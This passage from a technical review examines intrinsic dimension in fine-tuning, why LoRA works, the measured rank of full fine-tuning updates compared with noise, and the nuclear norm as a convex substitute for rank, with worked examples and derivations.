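Across all 14 styles, the rank correlation between low intrinsic dimension and high test accuracy was 0.93 for the 4B model and 0.75 for the 1B model. Changing the threshold changed these correlations by at most 0.03. Wrong solutions raised the intrinsic dimension, from 3.9 million to 2.7 billion when half of the one- or two-sentence solutions led to wrong answers.

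The method itself produces some of the correlation. The threshold is the same for all styles, so a style that gives higher accuracy at every size will also cross it at a smaller size. The perplexity of the worked solutions under the model before fine-tuning takes much less compute to measure, and it reached a correlation of 0.82 for the 4B model.

These counts are in the millions, whereas Aghajanyan and colleagues found hundreds, but this doesn't show that reasoning needs thousands of times more parameters. Even rank-1 LoRA on two matrices per layer takes about 0.3 million parameters in the 4B model, so this method could not have found a value as low as 200. Prasad and colleagues note that any such method gives only an upper bound.

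### Reinforcement learning with thirteen parameters

Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, avoided this lower limit by changing each weight matrix W only by

ΔW = U S (v₁P₁ + v₂P₂ + ...) Vᵀ

U, S and V contain only the two largest singular values of W and the corresponding singular vectors, and the Pᵢ are fixed random 2 by 2 matrices. Training adjusts only the vᵢ. Many weight matrices can share the same vᵢ, so the whole update can have as few as one trainable parameter.

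Morris and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on GSM8K by reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for correct final answers. It scored 91 percent with 13 trainable parameters and 95 percent with 120. Supervised training on worked solutions reached only 83 and 84 percent, respectively. Morris and colleagues suggest that supervised training has to store many details of the example solutions that are irrelevant to getting the answer right.

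How impressive the 91 percent is depends on the model's accuracy before fine-tuning, which the paper gives as 76 percent in the text but 88.2 percent in the main results table. Full fine-tuning reaches 91.7 percent in the same table. If the table is right, the model exceeded 90 percent of full performance before any fine-tuning, so its intrinsic dimension on GSM8K is zero by the definition of Li and colleagues.

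Results for a model trained on harder problems are more informative. Its average score on six mathematics tests was 40.3 percent before training, 50.1 percent with 13 parameters and 55.2 percent with full fine-tuning. Training 13 parameters gave 90 percent of the score from full fine-tuning but only two thirds of the improvement. The smallest update that gave 90 percent of the improvement had 392 parameters. The scores before training and after full fine-tuning come from an earlier paper, so small differences in testing may affect these shares.

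Larger Qwen2.5 models needed fewer parameters to reach 95 percent of their best performance, the same trend Aghajanyan and colleagues saw. Llama models needed about ten times as many as Qwen models. Morris and colleagues cite evidence that Qwen may have seen similar problems in pretraining.

Some researchers leave the weight matrices unchanged and train only steering vectors, fixed vectors added to a layer's activations for every input. In *Small Vectors, Big Effects*, Sinii, Balagansky and colleagues (2025) trained such vectors by reinforcement learning and recovered a large part of the gain from full fine-tuning. The vector in the last layer mostly made the model more likely to start its answer with words such as "To" and "Step". *Learning to Steer, Steering to See* (2026) uses a similar method with one trained vector in each of 16 layers. In image generation, *RL Post-Training in Diffusion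 Transformers Is Activation Steering* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning on steering vectors alone gave larger gains than those of two versions of the same model trained with ordinary reinforcement learning.

*Rethinking RL for LLM Reasoning* (2026) suggests a possible reason why so few parameters are enough. It finds that the benefit of reinforcement learning comes from re-ranking words at a few uncertain points in the text, and that the original model already gave these words a high probability. If so, most of the skill was already in the pretrained weights. But this is not evidence that those weights have low rank, since the steering vectors produced much of the same gain without changing any weight matrix.

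### What the number depends on

The 90 percent threshold can be easy to pass. In *Fine-tuning Happens in Tiny Subspaces* (Zhang, Liu and Shao, 2023), full fine-tuning brought RoBERTa-Base to 89.3 percent on MRPC, so the threshold would be 80.4 percent. Always giving the more common answer scores 68.4 percent, so reaching the threshold takes only 57 percent of the improvement that full fine-tuning makes over that score. On QQP, the model passed the threshold even with its 12 transformer blocks frozen and only the embeddings and classifier trained, scoring 82.8 percent against 91.7 for full fine-tuning.

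Li and colleagues had already found that intrinsic dimension depends heavily on the accuracy threshold. On a set of small photographs, an image classifier with 280,000 parameters needed 1,000 to 2,000 dimensions to pass a threshold based on a weaker network's accuracy, and 20,000 to 50,000 to pass one based on its own accuracy.

The task affects intrinsic dimension even more. Li and colleagues shuffled the labels of the MNIST digits, so that a network could only memorise them. With the same architecture, the intrinsic dimension rose from 750 to 190,000, although they had to use training accuracy to measure it for the shuffled labels. Both networks started from the same kind of random matrices, so the rank of the starting weights cannot explain the 250-fold difference.

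The choice of directions matters too. Zhang, Liu and Shao first fully fine-tuned BERT-Base, saving 32 checkpoints (64 for the largest task). For each layer, they then replaced the random P with the main directions of the path through these checkpoints. When they retrained the model from its pretrained weights along 32 of these directions per layer, it averaged 81.2 on eight language tasks, compared with 82.1 for full fine-tuning and 72.5 for 32 random directions per layer.

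This is less surprising than it sounds, since the directions come from a path that ends at a good solution, so a good solution should lie in or near their span. When Zhang, Liu and Shao used eight directions taken from eight checkpoints, one for each task, the average score was 82.5. Leaving out the checkpoint for the task being tested lowered the average to 76.5. They also kept the embeddings and the classifier fully trainable, which adds tens of millions of parameters to the 32 per layer.

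A measured intrinsic dimension is therefore an upper bound on the number of parameters a task needs, since better directions or a better optimiser might succeed with fewer. Aghajanyan and colleagues expected the true values for their tasks to be much lower than those they reported.

Fine-tuning can work in randomly chosen subspaces, so there is no one special subspace in which it takes place. *Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training* (2026) treats the intrinsic dimension as the size of an "effective fine-tuning subspace". It argues that training 8,192 weights of a model with 1.28 billion parameters must work worse than a low-rank update, because those weights capture only about six millionths of that subspace. But a random subspace of 8,192 dimensions would capture just as little of it, and Aghajanyan and colleagues fine-tuned models successfully in random subspaces with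 far fewer dimensions. The 2026 paper also gives RoBERTa-Base an intrinsic dimension of about 200 on MRPC, but that value is for RoBERTa-Large.

*Geometry of Decision Making in Language Models* (2025) and similar work study the intrinsic dimension of a model's activations, which differs from the intrinsic dimension of fine-tuning. It describes the shape of a cloud of points. For example, activation vectors that lie along a curved line in a 4096-dimensional space have intrinsic dimension one. Measuring the intrinsic dimension of activations involves no training and no performance threshold.

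### Why a random subspace can be enough

Li and colleagues found intrinsic dimension by experiment and did not explain why the threshold exists. Larsen, Fort and colleagues (2021), in *How many degrees of freedom do we need to train deep networks*, gave a geometric explanation. Consider all the parameter settings whose loss is below some target. A random d-dimensional slice through the starting point either meets this low-loss region or misses it. If the region were a flat set of dimension s, a random slice would typically meet it when d + s is at least D. For a region of another shape, a measure of how wide it looks from the starting point takes the place of s. Larsen and colleagues use the squared Gaussian width w², which comes from averaging the region's apparent extent over random directions. The chance of success then jumps from near zero to near one around

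d* = D − w²

They also worked out a case where the loss is a quadratic bowl with curvatures λ₁, λ₂, ..., λ_D. Suppose that the starting point is at distance R from the minimum, and that training succeeds if it gets within ε of the lowest loss. The threshold is then at most about

Σᵢ λᵢR² / (λᵢR² + 2ε)

A steep direction, for which λᵢR² is much larger than 2ε, adds nearly one to this sum, and a flat direction adds nearly zero. Intrinsic dimension is therefore roughly the number of directions in which the weights have to be right. A smaller R or a larger ε lowers it.

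Larsen and colleagues tested how intrinsic dimension depends on the starting point in image classifiers with up to about 272,000 parameters. Training the whole network for a few steps before choosing the random subspace reduced the number of dimensions needed to reach high accuracy. This may explain why intrinsic dimension fell during RoBERTa's pretraining. Pretraining may bring the weights closer to good solutions for many tasks, so that a smaller random subspace is enough to reach one.

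*Predicting When Random Low-Dimensional Reparameterizations Train Neural Networks* (Cheng, Eslamian and colleagues, 2026) shows that the number of dimensions needed depends on the direction from the starting point to the solution, as well as on distance and curvature. Two problems with the same curvatures and the same distance can need different numbers of dimensions if the solution lies along steep directions in one and flat directions in the other. None of these quantities is a singular value of a weight matrix.

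### Two examples that separate intrinsic dimension from rank

Suppose that fine-tuning a 1000 by 1000 matrix W₀ succeeds whenever k independent weighted sums of its million entries take the right values. If training can move the matrix only within a random k-dimensional subspace, these conditions become k linear equations in k unknowns:

(aᵢ · P) z = bᵢ − aᵢ · W₀, for i = 1, ..., k

Here aᵢ holds the weights of the i-th sum, bᵢ is its required value, and W₀ is written as one long vector. Because P is random, the equations have a solution with probability one. With fewer than k trainable numbers, they have a solution only for special values of the bᵢ.

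The number of dimensions needed is therefore k, whether W₀ is the zero matrix (rank 0), the identity matrix (rank 1000) or anything in between, because W₀ affects only the right-hand side of the equations. The ten-sum problem of Li and colleagues is an example with k = 10. The update need not have low rank either. With k = 1, it is a single random matrix multiplied by one trained number, and has rank 1000.

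In the opposite case, fine-tuning starts from the zero matrix, which has the lowest possible rank. Suppose it has to reproduce a 1000 by 1000 matrix T of random numbers, and that success means capturing 90 percent of T's squared Frobenius norm. T has a million entries, and a random d-dimensional subspace captures on average a share d/1,000,000 of the squared norm of any fixed target, because all directions are equally likely. Reaching 90 percent therefore takes about 900,000 dimensions. Cheng and colleagues give the equivalent formula for the squared remaining distance, which is on average 1 − d/D of its original value, where D is the total number of dimensions.

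The result would be the same if T had rank one, even though two vectors of 1000 numbers describe such a matrix exactly, because the share that a random subspace captures depends on the number of entries in T and not on its rank. In the first example the loss is flat in all but k directions, while in the second it is equally steep in all million directions.

RoBERTa-Base, a real model, also has a low intrinsic dimension without having markedly low-rank weights. Its layer-aware intrinsic dimension on MRPC is 896, out of about 125 million parameters, but by the figures in *VeFA*, the energy in its weight matrices is only slightly more concentrated than in a random matrix. Aghajanyan and colleagues did not infer low-rank weights from their results. They wrote that, for tasks to compress well, "we must expect pre-trained representations to have a considerable measure of complexity".

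## The rank of fine-tuning updates, and why LoRA works

The intrinsic dimension that Aghajanyan and colleagues measured is a number of trainable parameters, not a rank. It inspired Hu and colleagues to hypothesize that the update ΔW, rather than the pretrained matrix W₀, has a low "intrinsic rank", and they built LoRA on that hypothesis.

### How LoRA works

For an m by n weight matrix, LoRA replaces W₀x with

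(W₀ + (α/r) B A) x

where B is m by r, A is r by n, and α is a constant that sets the scale of the update.

1. A starts with random entries and B starts at zero, so the model initially behaves exactly like the pretrained one.
2. Training adjusts A and B, and leaves W₀ as it was.
3. After training, the user can add (α/r)BA to W₀, so the adapted model runs as fast as the original. Subtracting this product and adding another one switches the model to a different task.

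The first training step shows what the rank limit does. Let G be the gradient of the loss with respect to the full matrix. With plain gradient descent and learning rate η, full fine-tuning changes the matrix by −ηG. In LoRA, only B moves at first, because A has no effect on the output while B is zero. The change to the matrix is then

−η (α/r)² G AᵀA

as Shuttleworth, Andreas and colleagues (2024), in *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning*, derive. AᵀA has rank r, so LoRA keeps only the part of the gradient step that acts on r random input directions. Later steps can turn those directions, because A then changes too.

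Hu and colleagues tested very small ranks on GPT-3, whose vectors have 12,288 entries. Rank-1 updates to the query and value matrices gave 73.4 percent accuracy on WikiSQL, a test of turning questions into database queries. Rank 8 gave 73.8 percent, rank 64 gave 73.5 and full fine-tuning gave 73.8, with random variation of about half a point. A rank-8 and a rank-64 update in a middle layer had only about one strong direction in common, and the researchers suggest that the others are mostly noise. They did not expect small ranks to work for every task. A task in a language missing from the pretraining data, for example, might require retraining the whole model.

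### Few parameters and low rank are different restrictions

An update can have full rank but very few degrees of freedom. For example, a fixed random 1000 by 1000 matrix multiplied by one trained number has full rank but only one degree of freedom. A rank-one update of the same size, uvᵀ, has 1,999, because u and v have 2,000 entries in total, and multiplying u by any nonzero number while dividing v by it leaves the product unchanged. For rank r, the count is r(2000 − r), slightly below the 2000r numbers that LoRA trains.

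The two kinds of restriction also lead to different updates. The 1000 × 1000 matrices of rank at most r form a set of dimension 1,000,000 − (1000 − r)², so a random d-dimensional subspace contains a non-zero matrix of rank r or less only if d is greater than (1000 − r)². For d = 1000, every non-zero update in the subspace therefore has rank at least 969. The random-subspace updates of Aghajanyan and colleagues were thus probably close to full rank in each large matrix, even though a few hundred or a few thousand numbers determined them.

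Aghajanyan and colleagues' results do not directly support a low-rank hypothesis, though some later papers are unclear about this. Shuttleworth and colleagues, for example, credit Aghajanyan and colleagues with arguing that fine-tuning updates have low intrinsic rank.

### Full fine-tuning produces high-rank updates

Biderman, Portes and colleagues (2024), in *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less*, trained all the weights of Llama-2-7B, with no limit on rank, on up to 20 billion tokens of Python code and saved eight checkpoints. At each checkpoint, they counted the directions needed to hold 90 percent of the energy in each matrix's update. After only 0.25 billion tokens, this number was already 10 to 100 times the ranks that LoRA users typically choose. It rose with further training and was higher in the feed-forward matrices than in the attention matrices.

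Biderman and colleagues closely examined one query matrix. Its pretrained weights needed about 2,000 of 4,096 directions, about as many as noise would, and the singular values of the fine-tuning update had a similar shape. Adding weak Gaussian noise to the weights gave a similar spectrum to fine-tuning them, and the researchers saw nothing extraordinary in the fine-tuned spectra.

Shuttleworth and colleagues fine-tuned RoBERTa-Base on MNLI, where the task is to judge whether one sentence follows from another. The updates from full fine-tuning consistently had an effective rank above 400 out of 768, compared with about 610 for a random square matrix. Rank-8 LoRA reached almost the same accuracy, 87.0 percent versus 87.5, even though its updates have an effective rank of at most 8. LoRA with r = 768, which puts no limit on rank, still gave more concentrated updates than full fine-tuning, and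 their effective rank stayed below 50 when α was fixed at 8.

LoRA and full fine-tuning also affect the matrix's singular vectors differently. Shuttleworth and colleagues compared the strongest singular vectors of each fine-tuned matrix with all the singular vectors of W₀. After full fine-tuning, the strongest vectors closely matched old ones, but after low-rank LoRA, some had little similarity to any old vector. The researchers call these intruder dimensions. In LLaMA2-7B they appeared at ranks up to 256, but not in a model trained on mathematics with rank 2048.

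Intruder dimensions seem to add little to performance on the new task while worsening the model's predictions on pretraining text. In a LLaMA2-7B model fine-tuned on mathematics with rank 256, Shuttleworth and colleagues shrank the strongest intruder in each matrix to 30 percent of its size. Test accuracy fell by 0.1 percent, while the damage from fine-tuning to the model's predictions on pretraining text fell by a third. Shrinking pretrained singular vectors of similar size increased that damage.

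Hu and colleagues had seen a related effect in GPT-3, where LoRA greatly amplified directions in which a pretrained query matrix was weak. The rank-4 update to that matrix had a Frobenius norm of 6.91, while the pretrained matrix had a norm of only 0.32 along the same directions and 21.67 along its own four strongest directions.

### Measuring updates against noise

Whether an update counts as "high rank" in these studies depends on the measure, as it does for pretrained weights. Altaf tested this by training all the weights of Qwen2.5-0.5B and SmolLM2-360M on equal numbers of tokens from four kinds of text: instructions with answers, Wikipedia articles, Python code, and the same Wikipedia articles with the words shuffled within each article. The shuffled articles keep the words and their frequencies but leave little else to learn.

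In a fifth kind of training, Altaf started from the Qwen model trained on instructions and applied direct preference optimisation, which raises the probability of preferred answers relative to rejected ones. A control run used the same pairs but swapped the preferred and rejected answers in a random half of them, so there was no overall preference to learn.

The table gives averages over all attention and feed-forward matrices, as percentages of full rank. The last column is for SmolLM2, and the others are for Qwen.

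| Matrix | Threshold count | Effective rank | 90 percent energy rank | Stable rank | Stable rank, SmolLM2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Update: instructions | 97.3 | 81.6 | 54.1 | 9.7 | 2.5 |
| Update: Wikipedia | 97.2 | 81.0 | 53.1 | 9.3 | 2.0 |
| Update: code | 97.5 | 81.7 | 54.3 | 9.4 | 3.4 |
| Update: scrambled words | 94.1 | 74.5 | 44.0 | 4.2 | 0.9 |
| Update: preferences | 96.6 | 81.0 | 53.6 | 5.3 | – |
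| Update: half-swapped preferences | 96.7 | 81.1 | 53.7 | 5.5 | – |
| Pretrained weights | 97.6 | 84.6 | 59.0 | 17.8 | 14.0 |
| Noise | 99.6 | 92.8 | 71.6 | 43.6 | 35.4 |

Excluding the scrambled words, the rank of the updates is below that of noise by 2 to 5 percent on the threshold count, 12 to 35 percent on the effective rank and the energy rank, and 78 to 94 percent on the stable rank. An update has a few strong directions and a long tail of weak ones, and the tail accounts for most of the directions and most of the energy. Altaf at first thought updates looked like noise because the first measure tried was the threshold count.

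On average, the updates are also more concentrated than the pretrained weights, but they are still far from rank 8. For the instruction update to Qwen's query matrices, the average stable rank is 3.2 percent of 896, or about 29. At that stable rank, eight directions hold at most 28 percent of the energy, so the best rank-8 approximation has an error of at least 85 percent of the update's Frobenius norm.

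We can infer little about what a model learned from how concentrated its update is. In Qwen, the updates from instructions, Wikipedia and code have almost the same stable rank. In SmolLM2, their stable ranks differ by more than those of two runs with different random seeds, but the instruction update falls between the other two. The model trained on real preferences ranked the preferred answer higher for 65 percent of held-out pairs, and the control did so for 51 percent, about chance, yet their updates have nearly the same shape. Training on scrambled words gave the most concentrated updates, with a single direction holding 21 percent of the energy in SmolLM2. Altaf tested whether these updates mainly favour frequent words, but the updates from instructions and code partly do that too, so the higher concentration remains unexplained.

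Updates with similarly shaped spectra can still have different directions. Altaf compared the 16 strongest output directions of pairs of Qwen updates, on a scale where identical subspaces score 1 and random ones about 0.04. Pairs trained on the same kind of text scored 0.26 to 0.32, while pairs trained on different kinds scored 0.20 to 0.22. The kind of text therefore influences which directions an update uses.

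The results also hold for thirteen pairs of released models with up to 8 billion parameters, such as a base model and its instruction-tuned version. Across these pairs, the threshold count was 91 to 99 percent of full rank, and the stable rank was 1.6 to 27 times lower than for noise. For Qwen3-8B, the largest model, the threshold count was 98.0 percent and the stable rank was 8.2 percent, compared with 99.6 and 37.3 percent for noise.

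### Rounding can add rank that training did not

Some of the tail in a measured update may come from rounding. Many released models use bf16, a 16-bit format that keeps eight significant binary digits. Near 0.1, neighbouring bf16 numbers are about 0.0005 apart. Altaf used a learning rate of 0.00002, and Adam moves a weight by roughly the learning rate at each step, so a weight of 0.1 stored in bf16 would round back to 0.1 after each step. Altaf's first experiments stored the weights in bf16, and between 77 and 98 percent of the weights never changed. The later experiments kept the weights in 32 bits.

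Rounding the released weights before and after fine-tuning also adds a small, noise-like error to their difference. This error has many tiny singular values, which can raise the threshold count but barely affect the stable rank. Altaf simulated the error and counted how many of each update's singular values were larger than rounding could produce. For most pairs, at least 91 percent were. For OLMo 2 1B, only 13 percent were in the preference-training stage and 3 percent in the reinforcement-learning stage, and 39 and 52 percent of the entries in these updates were exactly zero. Such updates may therefore appear nearly full rank mostly because the saved weights were rounded.

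### A random update of the same size

Other researchers have measured the effective rank of the fine-tuned matrix W₀ + ΔW instead of the update. Wu and colleagues found that post-training, the fine-tuning that turns a base model into an assistant, barely changes the effective rank of the weights. They took this as evidence that post-training is superficial. Altaf found the same in Qwen3-0.6B, where post-training changes the effective rank by 0.13 percent.

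But a harmful random update changes the effective rank almost as little as the real update does. Altaf added Gaussian noise to each matrix of the base model, with the same Frobenius norm as the real update to that matrix. The effective rank changed by only 0.5 percent, although the noise cut accuracy on GSM8K from 59.5 percent to about 5 percent. The real update produces the instruction-tuned model, which scores 64.5 percent with its own prompt format.

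A second control used an update with the same singular values as the real one but in random directions, and accuracy fell to 5.8 percent. This update has the same rank by any measure, including stable rank, as the one that turns the base model into a working assistant. The test covers one model and one task, but it shows that a rank measure alone cannot determine whether an update is useful.

Altaf also truncated the real update of Qwen3-0.6B, keeping only the strongest directions in each matrix, as many as the stable rank. This removed 59 percent of the update's energy but lowered accuracy on 300 GSM8K problems only from 63.4 to 59.3 percent. However, it isn't clear how much of the accuracy depends on the update at all, because the base model already scored 59.5 percent on the full test with a different prompt.

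### When LoRA matches full fine-tuning

If full fine-tuning gives high-rank updates, we might expect LoRA to do worse, and sometimes it does. Biderman and colleagues trained Llama-2-7B on 20 billion tokens of code. Full fine-tuning solved 26.3 percent of the programming problems in the HumanEval benchmark, and LoRA with rank 256 solved 22.4 percent. After training on a similar amount of mathematical text, the best GSM8K score was 29.3 percent for full fine-tuning and 20.3 percent for LoRA.

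On much smaller sets of questions and answers, LoRA matched or nearly matched full fine-tuning at high rank. For code, LoRA reached 35.8, 41.7 and 49.8 percent at ranks 16, 64 and 256 after four passes through the data, while full fine-tuning peaked at 49.7. For mathematics, LoRA reached 62.4 percent at rank 64, against 64.2 for full fine-tuning. Models trained with LoRA generally kept more of their other abilities.

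*LoRA Without Regret* (Thinking Machines Lab, 2025) recommends, as a rough rule for when LoRA is enough, applying it to all layers, especially the feed-forward ones, and choosing a rank high enough for the amount of information in the training data. The researchers trained Llama 3 and Qwen3 models with ranks from 1 to 512. At first, the loss fell equally fast for high-rank LoRA and full fine-tuning. Low-rank runs kept pace for a while, then fell behind, sooner at lower ranks. Layer choice mattered more than the number of parameters. In Llama-3.1-8B, LoRA with 0.24 billion parameters on the feed-forward matrices outperformed LoRA with 0.25 billion on the attention matrices.

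Thinking Machines Lab estimates capacity by assuming that a network can store about two bits per parameter and that a token of text contains about one bit to learn. At rank 256, LoRA on all layers of Llama-3.1-8B has 0.70 billion parameters, so it can store about 1.4 billion bits. The 20 billion tokens of code in the experiment by Biderman and colleagues contain about fourteen times that much, which is consistent with the gap they found. But the estimate does not explain their result on code questions, where rank 64 fell well short of full fine-tuning even though the adapter can store about 350 million bits and the dataset has only 73 million tokens. Thinking Machines Lab notes that the two-bit figure applies to very long training and does not describe how fast a model learns.

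Reinforcement learning needs far less capacity, because an answer graded only as correct or incorrect supplies at most about one bit. Thinking Machines Lab trained on about 10,000 mathematics problems with 32 answers each, which supplies at most about 320,000 bits, while rank-1 LoRA on Llama-3.1-8B has 3 million parameters. In these experiments, rank 1 matched full fine-tuning.

### What a successful low-rank update implies

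If a rank-r update works, then at least one good solution differs from the pretrained weights by a matrix of rank r or less. Full fine-tuning may not find that solution. Suppose that a 1000 by 1000 matrix can do a new task once the sum of its diagonal entries rises by 1. Adding 1 to a single diagonal entry is enough, and that update has rank one. But gradient descent on the squared error of the sum raises every diagonal entry by 0.001, because they all have the same gradient, and that update has rank 1000. Its Frobenius norm is only 0.032, compared with 1 for the rank-one update, so gradient descent has found the solution nearest the pretrained weights rather than a lowest-rank one.

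In reinforcement learning, full fine-tuning may produce high-rank updates even though low-rank ones would be enough. Altaf reports that Mukherjee and colleagues found full fine-tuning with reinforcement learning or on preferences gives updates with 99.2 to 99.8 percent of full rank by a counting measure, though rounding may account for part of that. Yet LoRA with rank 1 was enough in Thinking Machines Lab's reinforcement learning experiments. Biderman and colleagues note that their own high-rank updates do not rule out low-rank solutions that training did not find.

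The success of LoRA is even weaker evidence about the pretrained weights. Hu and colleagues suggest at the end of their paper that, since ΔW has low rank, W might be "rank-deficient as well". But LoRA itself limits the rank of ΔW, and in the diagonal example a rank-one update works for every possible starting matrix. Limiting the rank of W₀ also does far more damage than limiting the rank of ΔW. Rank 1 was enough for GPT-3's updates on WikiSQL, while plain truncation of LLaMA-7B's pretrained matrices to about 40 percent of full rank ruined the model.

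## The nuclear norm as a convex substitute for rank

The claim that pretrained weights are low-rank usually comes with a two-step explanation. Sheen and colleagues argue that training implicitly minimises the nuclear norm, and that a small nuclear norm encourages low rank because the nuclear norm is a convex relaxation of rank. The second step is older than transformers and can be examined separately. If some procedure finds the matrix with the smallest nuclear norm among all those that fit the data, when does that matrix have low rank?

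### Why rank is hard to minimise

Suppose that X is an unknown matrix and the data are p weighted sums of its entries. A single entry counts as one such sum. The natural problem is to find the lowest-rank matrix that agrees with them:

minimise rank(X) subject to A(X) = b

where A turns a matrix into its p weighted sums and b holds their known values.

Rank is hard to minimize with an algorithm that tries small changes to a matrix. Nearly every matrix has full rank and keeps it under small enough changes, so the algorithm gets the same value in every direction. For example, the diagonal matrix with entries 1 and ε has rank two for every non-zero ε, however small, and rank one only at ε = 0.

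Rank is also not convex. A convex function's value halfway between two points is never above the average of its values at those points. The diagonal matrices with entries (1, 0) and (0, 1) both have rank one, but their average has rank two. Convexity is useful because, if the objective and the set of permitted solutions are both convex, every local minimum is a global one, so a method that improves its answer in small steps cannot get stuck at a worse solution.

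Recht, Fazel and Parrilo (2007), in *Guaranteed Minimum-Rank Solutions of Linear Matrix Equations via Nuclear Norm Minimization*, point out that minimising rank under linear constraints is NP-hard, so no known algorithm solves every case in a reasonable time. For diagonal matrices, the problem amounts to finding the vector with the fewest non-zero entries that satisfies the constraints, which is already NP-hard. *Mixed-Projection Conic Optimization* (2020) gives a stronger result: minimising rank is as hard as any problem of optimising polynomials over the real numbers. This is because a limit on rank can force one entry of a matrix to be the product of two others. For example, the matrix with rows (1, x) and (y, z) has rank one exactly when z = xy. Majumdar (2026), in *Affine Rank Minimization is ER-Complete*, uses this kind of device to encode systems of polynomial equations in a matrix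 of rank at most 3, so the general problem remains hard even when the rank is fixed at a very small value.

Some cases are still manageable. In *Disjunctive Branch-and-Bound for Certifiably Optimal Low-Rank Matrix Completion*, Bertsimas, Cory-Wright and colleagues (2023) fill in partly observed matrices by splitting the possible solutions into regions and discarding those that provably cannot contain the best one. Within hours, they found solutions proven optimal or nearly optimal for problems with up to 2,500 rows or columns and rank up to 5. But many weight matrices in language models are larger than that, and the ranks measured in them are all far above 5.

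### Definition and basic properties

The nuclear norm of a matrix is the sum of its singular values:

‖X‖* = s1 + s2 + ...

The matrix with rows (3, 0) and (4, 5) has singular values √45 and √5, so its nuclear norm is about 8.94. For any 2 by 2 matrix there is a shortcut. The squares of the entries add up to s1² + s2², and the absolute value of the determinant is s1 s2, so

‖X‖*² = (s1 + s2)² = (sum of squared entries) + 2 |determinant|

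Here this gives 50 + 30 = 80, the square of 8.94.

Equivalently, the nuclear norm of X is the largest value of ⟨X, Y⟩ over all matrices Y whose spectral norm is at most 1, where ⟨X, Y⟩ is the sum of the products of corresponding entries. The maximum is reached when Y has the same singular vectors as X, with every non-zero singular value replaced by 1. For a fixed Y, ⟨X, Y⟩ is linear in X, and the maximum of a set of linear functions is convex, so the nuclear norm is convex. Any Y of spectral norm at most 1 also gives a lower bound on the nuclear norm, which makes it possible to prove that a candidate solution is optimal.

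Doubling a matrix doubles its nuclear norm but leaves its rank unchanged, so a nuclear norm that falls during training might only mean that the weights have shrunk. Comparing nuclear norms gives information about rank only if the matrices have the same overall size. Among matrices of rank at most r with Frobenius norm F, the nuclear norm ranges from F, when only one singular value is nonzero, to F√r, when r singular values are equal and the rest are zero.

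### The best convex lower bound on rank

If X has rank r, its nuclear norm adds up r numbers, none larger than s1. It is therefore at most r s1, which gives

rank(X) ≥ ‖X‖* / s1

When a matrix's spectral norm s1 is at most 1, its nuclear norm is a lower bound on its rank. Fazel, Hindi and Boyd (2001), in *A Rank Minimization Heuristic with Application to Minimum Order System Approximation*, proved that the nuclear norm is the convex envelope of rank on the set of such matrices, meaning the largest convex function that never exceeds the rank there.

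The restriction on the spectral norm is necessary. Rank cannot exceed the smaller dimension of the matrix, so any convex lower bound on rank is also bounded above, and a convex function that is bounded above over all matrices must be constant. Since the zero matrix has rank zero, the best such lower bound is zero.

The proof uses the conjugate of a function f, written f*(Y), which is the largest value of ⟨X, Y⟩ − f(X) over all permitted X. This is how far a flat surface through the origin with slope Y has to drop to lie below f everywhere. Taking the conjugate again gives, at each point, the height of the highest such surface. Under technical conditions that hold here, the result is the convex envelope of f.

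1. Let f be the rank, on matrices with spectral norm at most 1, and let y1 ≥ y2 ≥ ... be the singular values of Y. An inequality of von Neumann's says that ⟨X, Y⟩ is at most the sum of the products of corresponding singular values of X and Y, with equality when the two matrices share their singular vectors. The best X of rank r therefore copies the top r singular vectors of Y and gives each the largest permitted singular value, 1. The result is (y1 − 1) + ... + (yr − 1). The best r includes exactly the terms with yi above 1, so f*(Y) is the sum of max(yi − 1, 0) over all i.
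2. Now take the conjugate of f* at a matrix Z with singular values zi, all at most 1. By the same inequality, this is the largest possible sum of the terms zi yi − max(yi − 1, 0). Each term rises with slope zi until yi reaches 1, and after that its slope is zi − 1, which is never positive. Setting every yi to 1 is therefore optimal, and the sum is z1 + z2 + ..., the nuclear norm of Z.

The theorem also implies that if every permitted matrix has spectral norm at most M, the smallest possible rank is at least the smallest nuclear norm divided by M. Fazel and colleagues used this for models of control systems, where the rank corresponds to the complexity of the model.

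Even the best convex bound can be far below the rank. The nuclear norm equals the rank on this set only if every non-zero singular value is 1. A 2 by 2 diagonal matrix with both entries equal to 0.01 has rank two and a nuclear norm of 0.02. Dividing the nuclear norm by the spectral norm tightens the bound, but for a matrix with one singular value of 10 and ninety-nine of 1, the bound is still only 10.9 and the rank is 100. The singular values of a large random square matrix average about 42 percent of the largest one, so the bound is about 42 percent of the rank.

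### The parallel with sparse vectors

The nuclear norm is a convex substitute for rank, just as the l1 norm, the sum of the absolute values of a vector's entries, is a convex substitute for the number of non-zero entries. The two cases coincide for a diagonal matrix, because its singular values are the absolute values of its diagonal entries.

An example with two unknowns shows why the l1 norm favours zeros. Suppose x + 2y = 2. The solution with the smallest sum of squares is (0.4, 0.8), which has no zeros, while the solution with the smallest l1 norm is (0, 1). The points with |x| + |y| at most some constant form a square whose corners lie on the axes, where one coordinate is zero. As the square grows, it usually first touches the line of solutions at a corner. A circle, which corresponds to the sum of squares, has no corners. For matrices, *A Singular Value Thresholding Algorithm for Matrix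 Completion* (Cai, Candès and Shen, 2008) describes the set with nuclear norm at most 1 as the convex hull of the rank-one matrices with spectral norm at most 1, so rank-one matrices correspond to the corners.

The square can also touch the line along a whole side. If x + y = 1, every point between (1, 0) and (0, 1) has the same l1 norm, so the sparse solutions have no advantage over the others. The same happens with matrices. In the earlier example of a 1000 by 1000 matrix whose diagonal sum had to rise by 1, gradient descent finds a full-rank update with nuclear norm 1, the smallest possible, and the rank-one update has the same norm.

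### Soft-thresholding the singular values

In practice the data are often noisy, so researchers add the nuclear norm to the error as a penalty. The simplest case has a fully observed matrix Y and looks for the X that minimises

½ ‖X − Y‖² + τ ‖X‖*

where the first norm is the Frobenius norm and τ sets the strength of the penalty. The squared distance contains the term −2⟨X, Y⟩, and by von Neumann's inequality this is most favourable when X and Y share their singular vectors. The problem then splits into a separate one for each singular value: minimise ½(xi − yi)² + τ xi over xi ≥ 0. The derivative is xi − yi + τ, so the solution is

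xi = max(yi − τ, 0)

Cai and colleagues call this singular value shrinkage, also known as soft-thresholding. Every singular value falls by τ, and those at or below τ become exactly zero. For the matrix with one singular value of 10 and ninety-nine of 1, a penalty of τ = 1 leaves one nonzero singular value, 9, so the rank falls from 100 to 1. With τ = 0.5, the rank is still 100.

Adding a squared Frobenius penalty (λ/2)‖X‖² instead gives xi = yi/(1 + λ). This shrinks all the singular values by the same factor, so none becomes zero and every scale-invariant measure of rank is unchanged.

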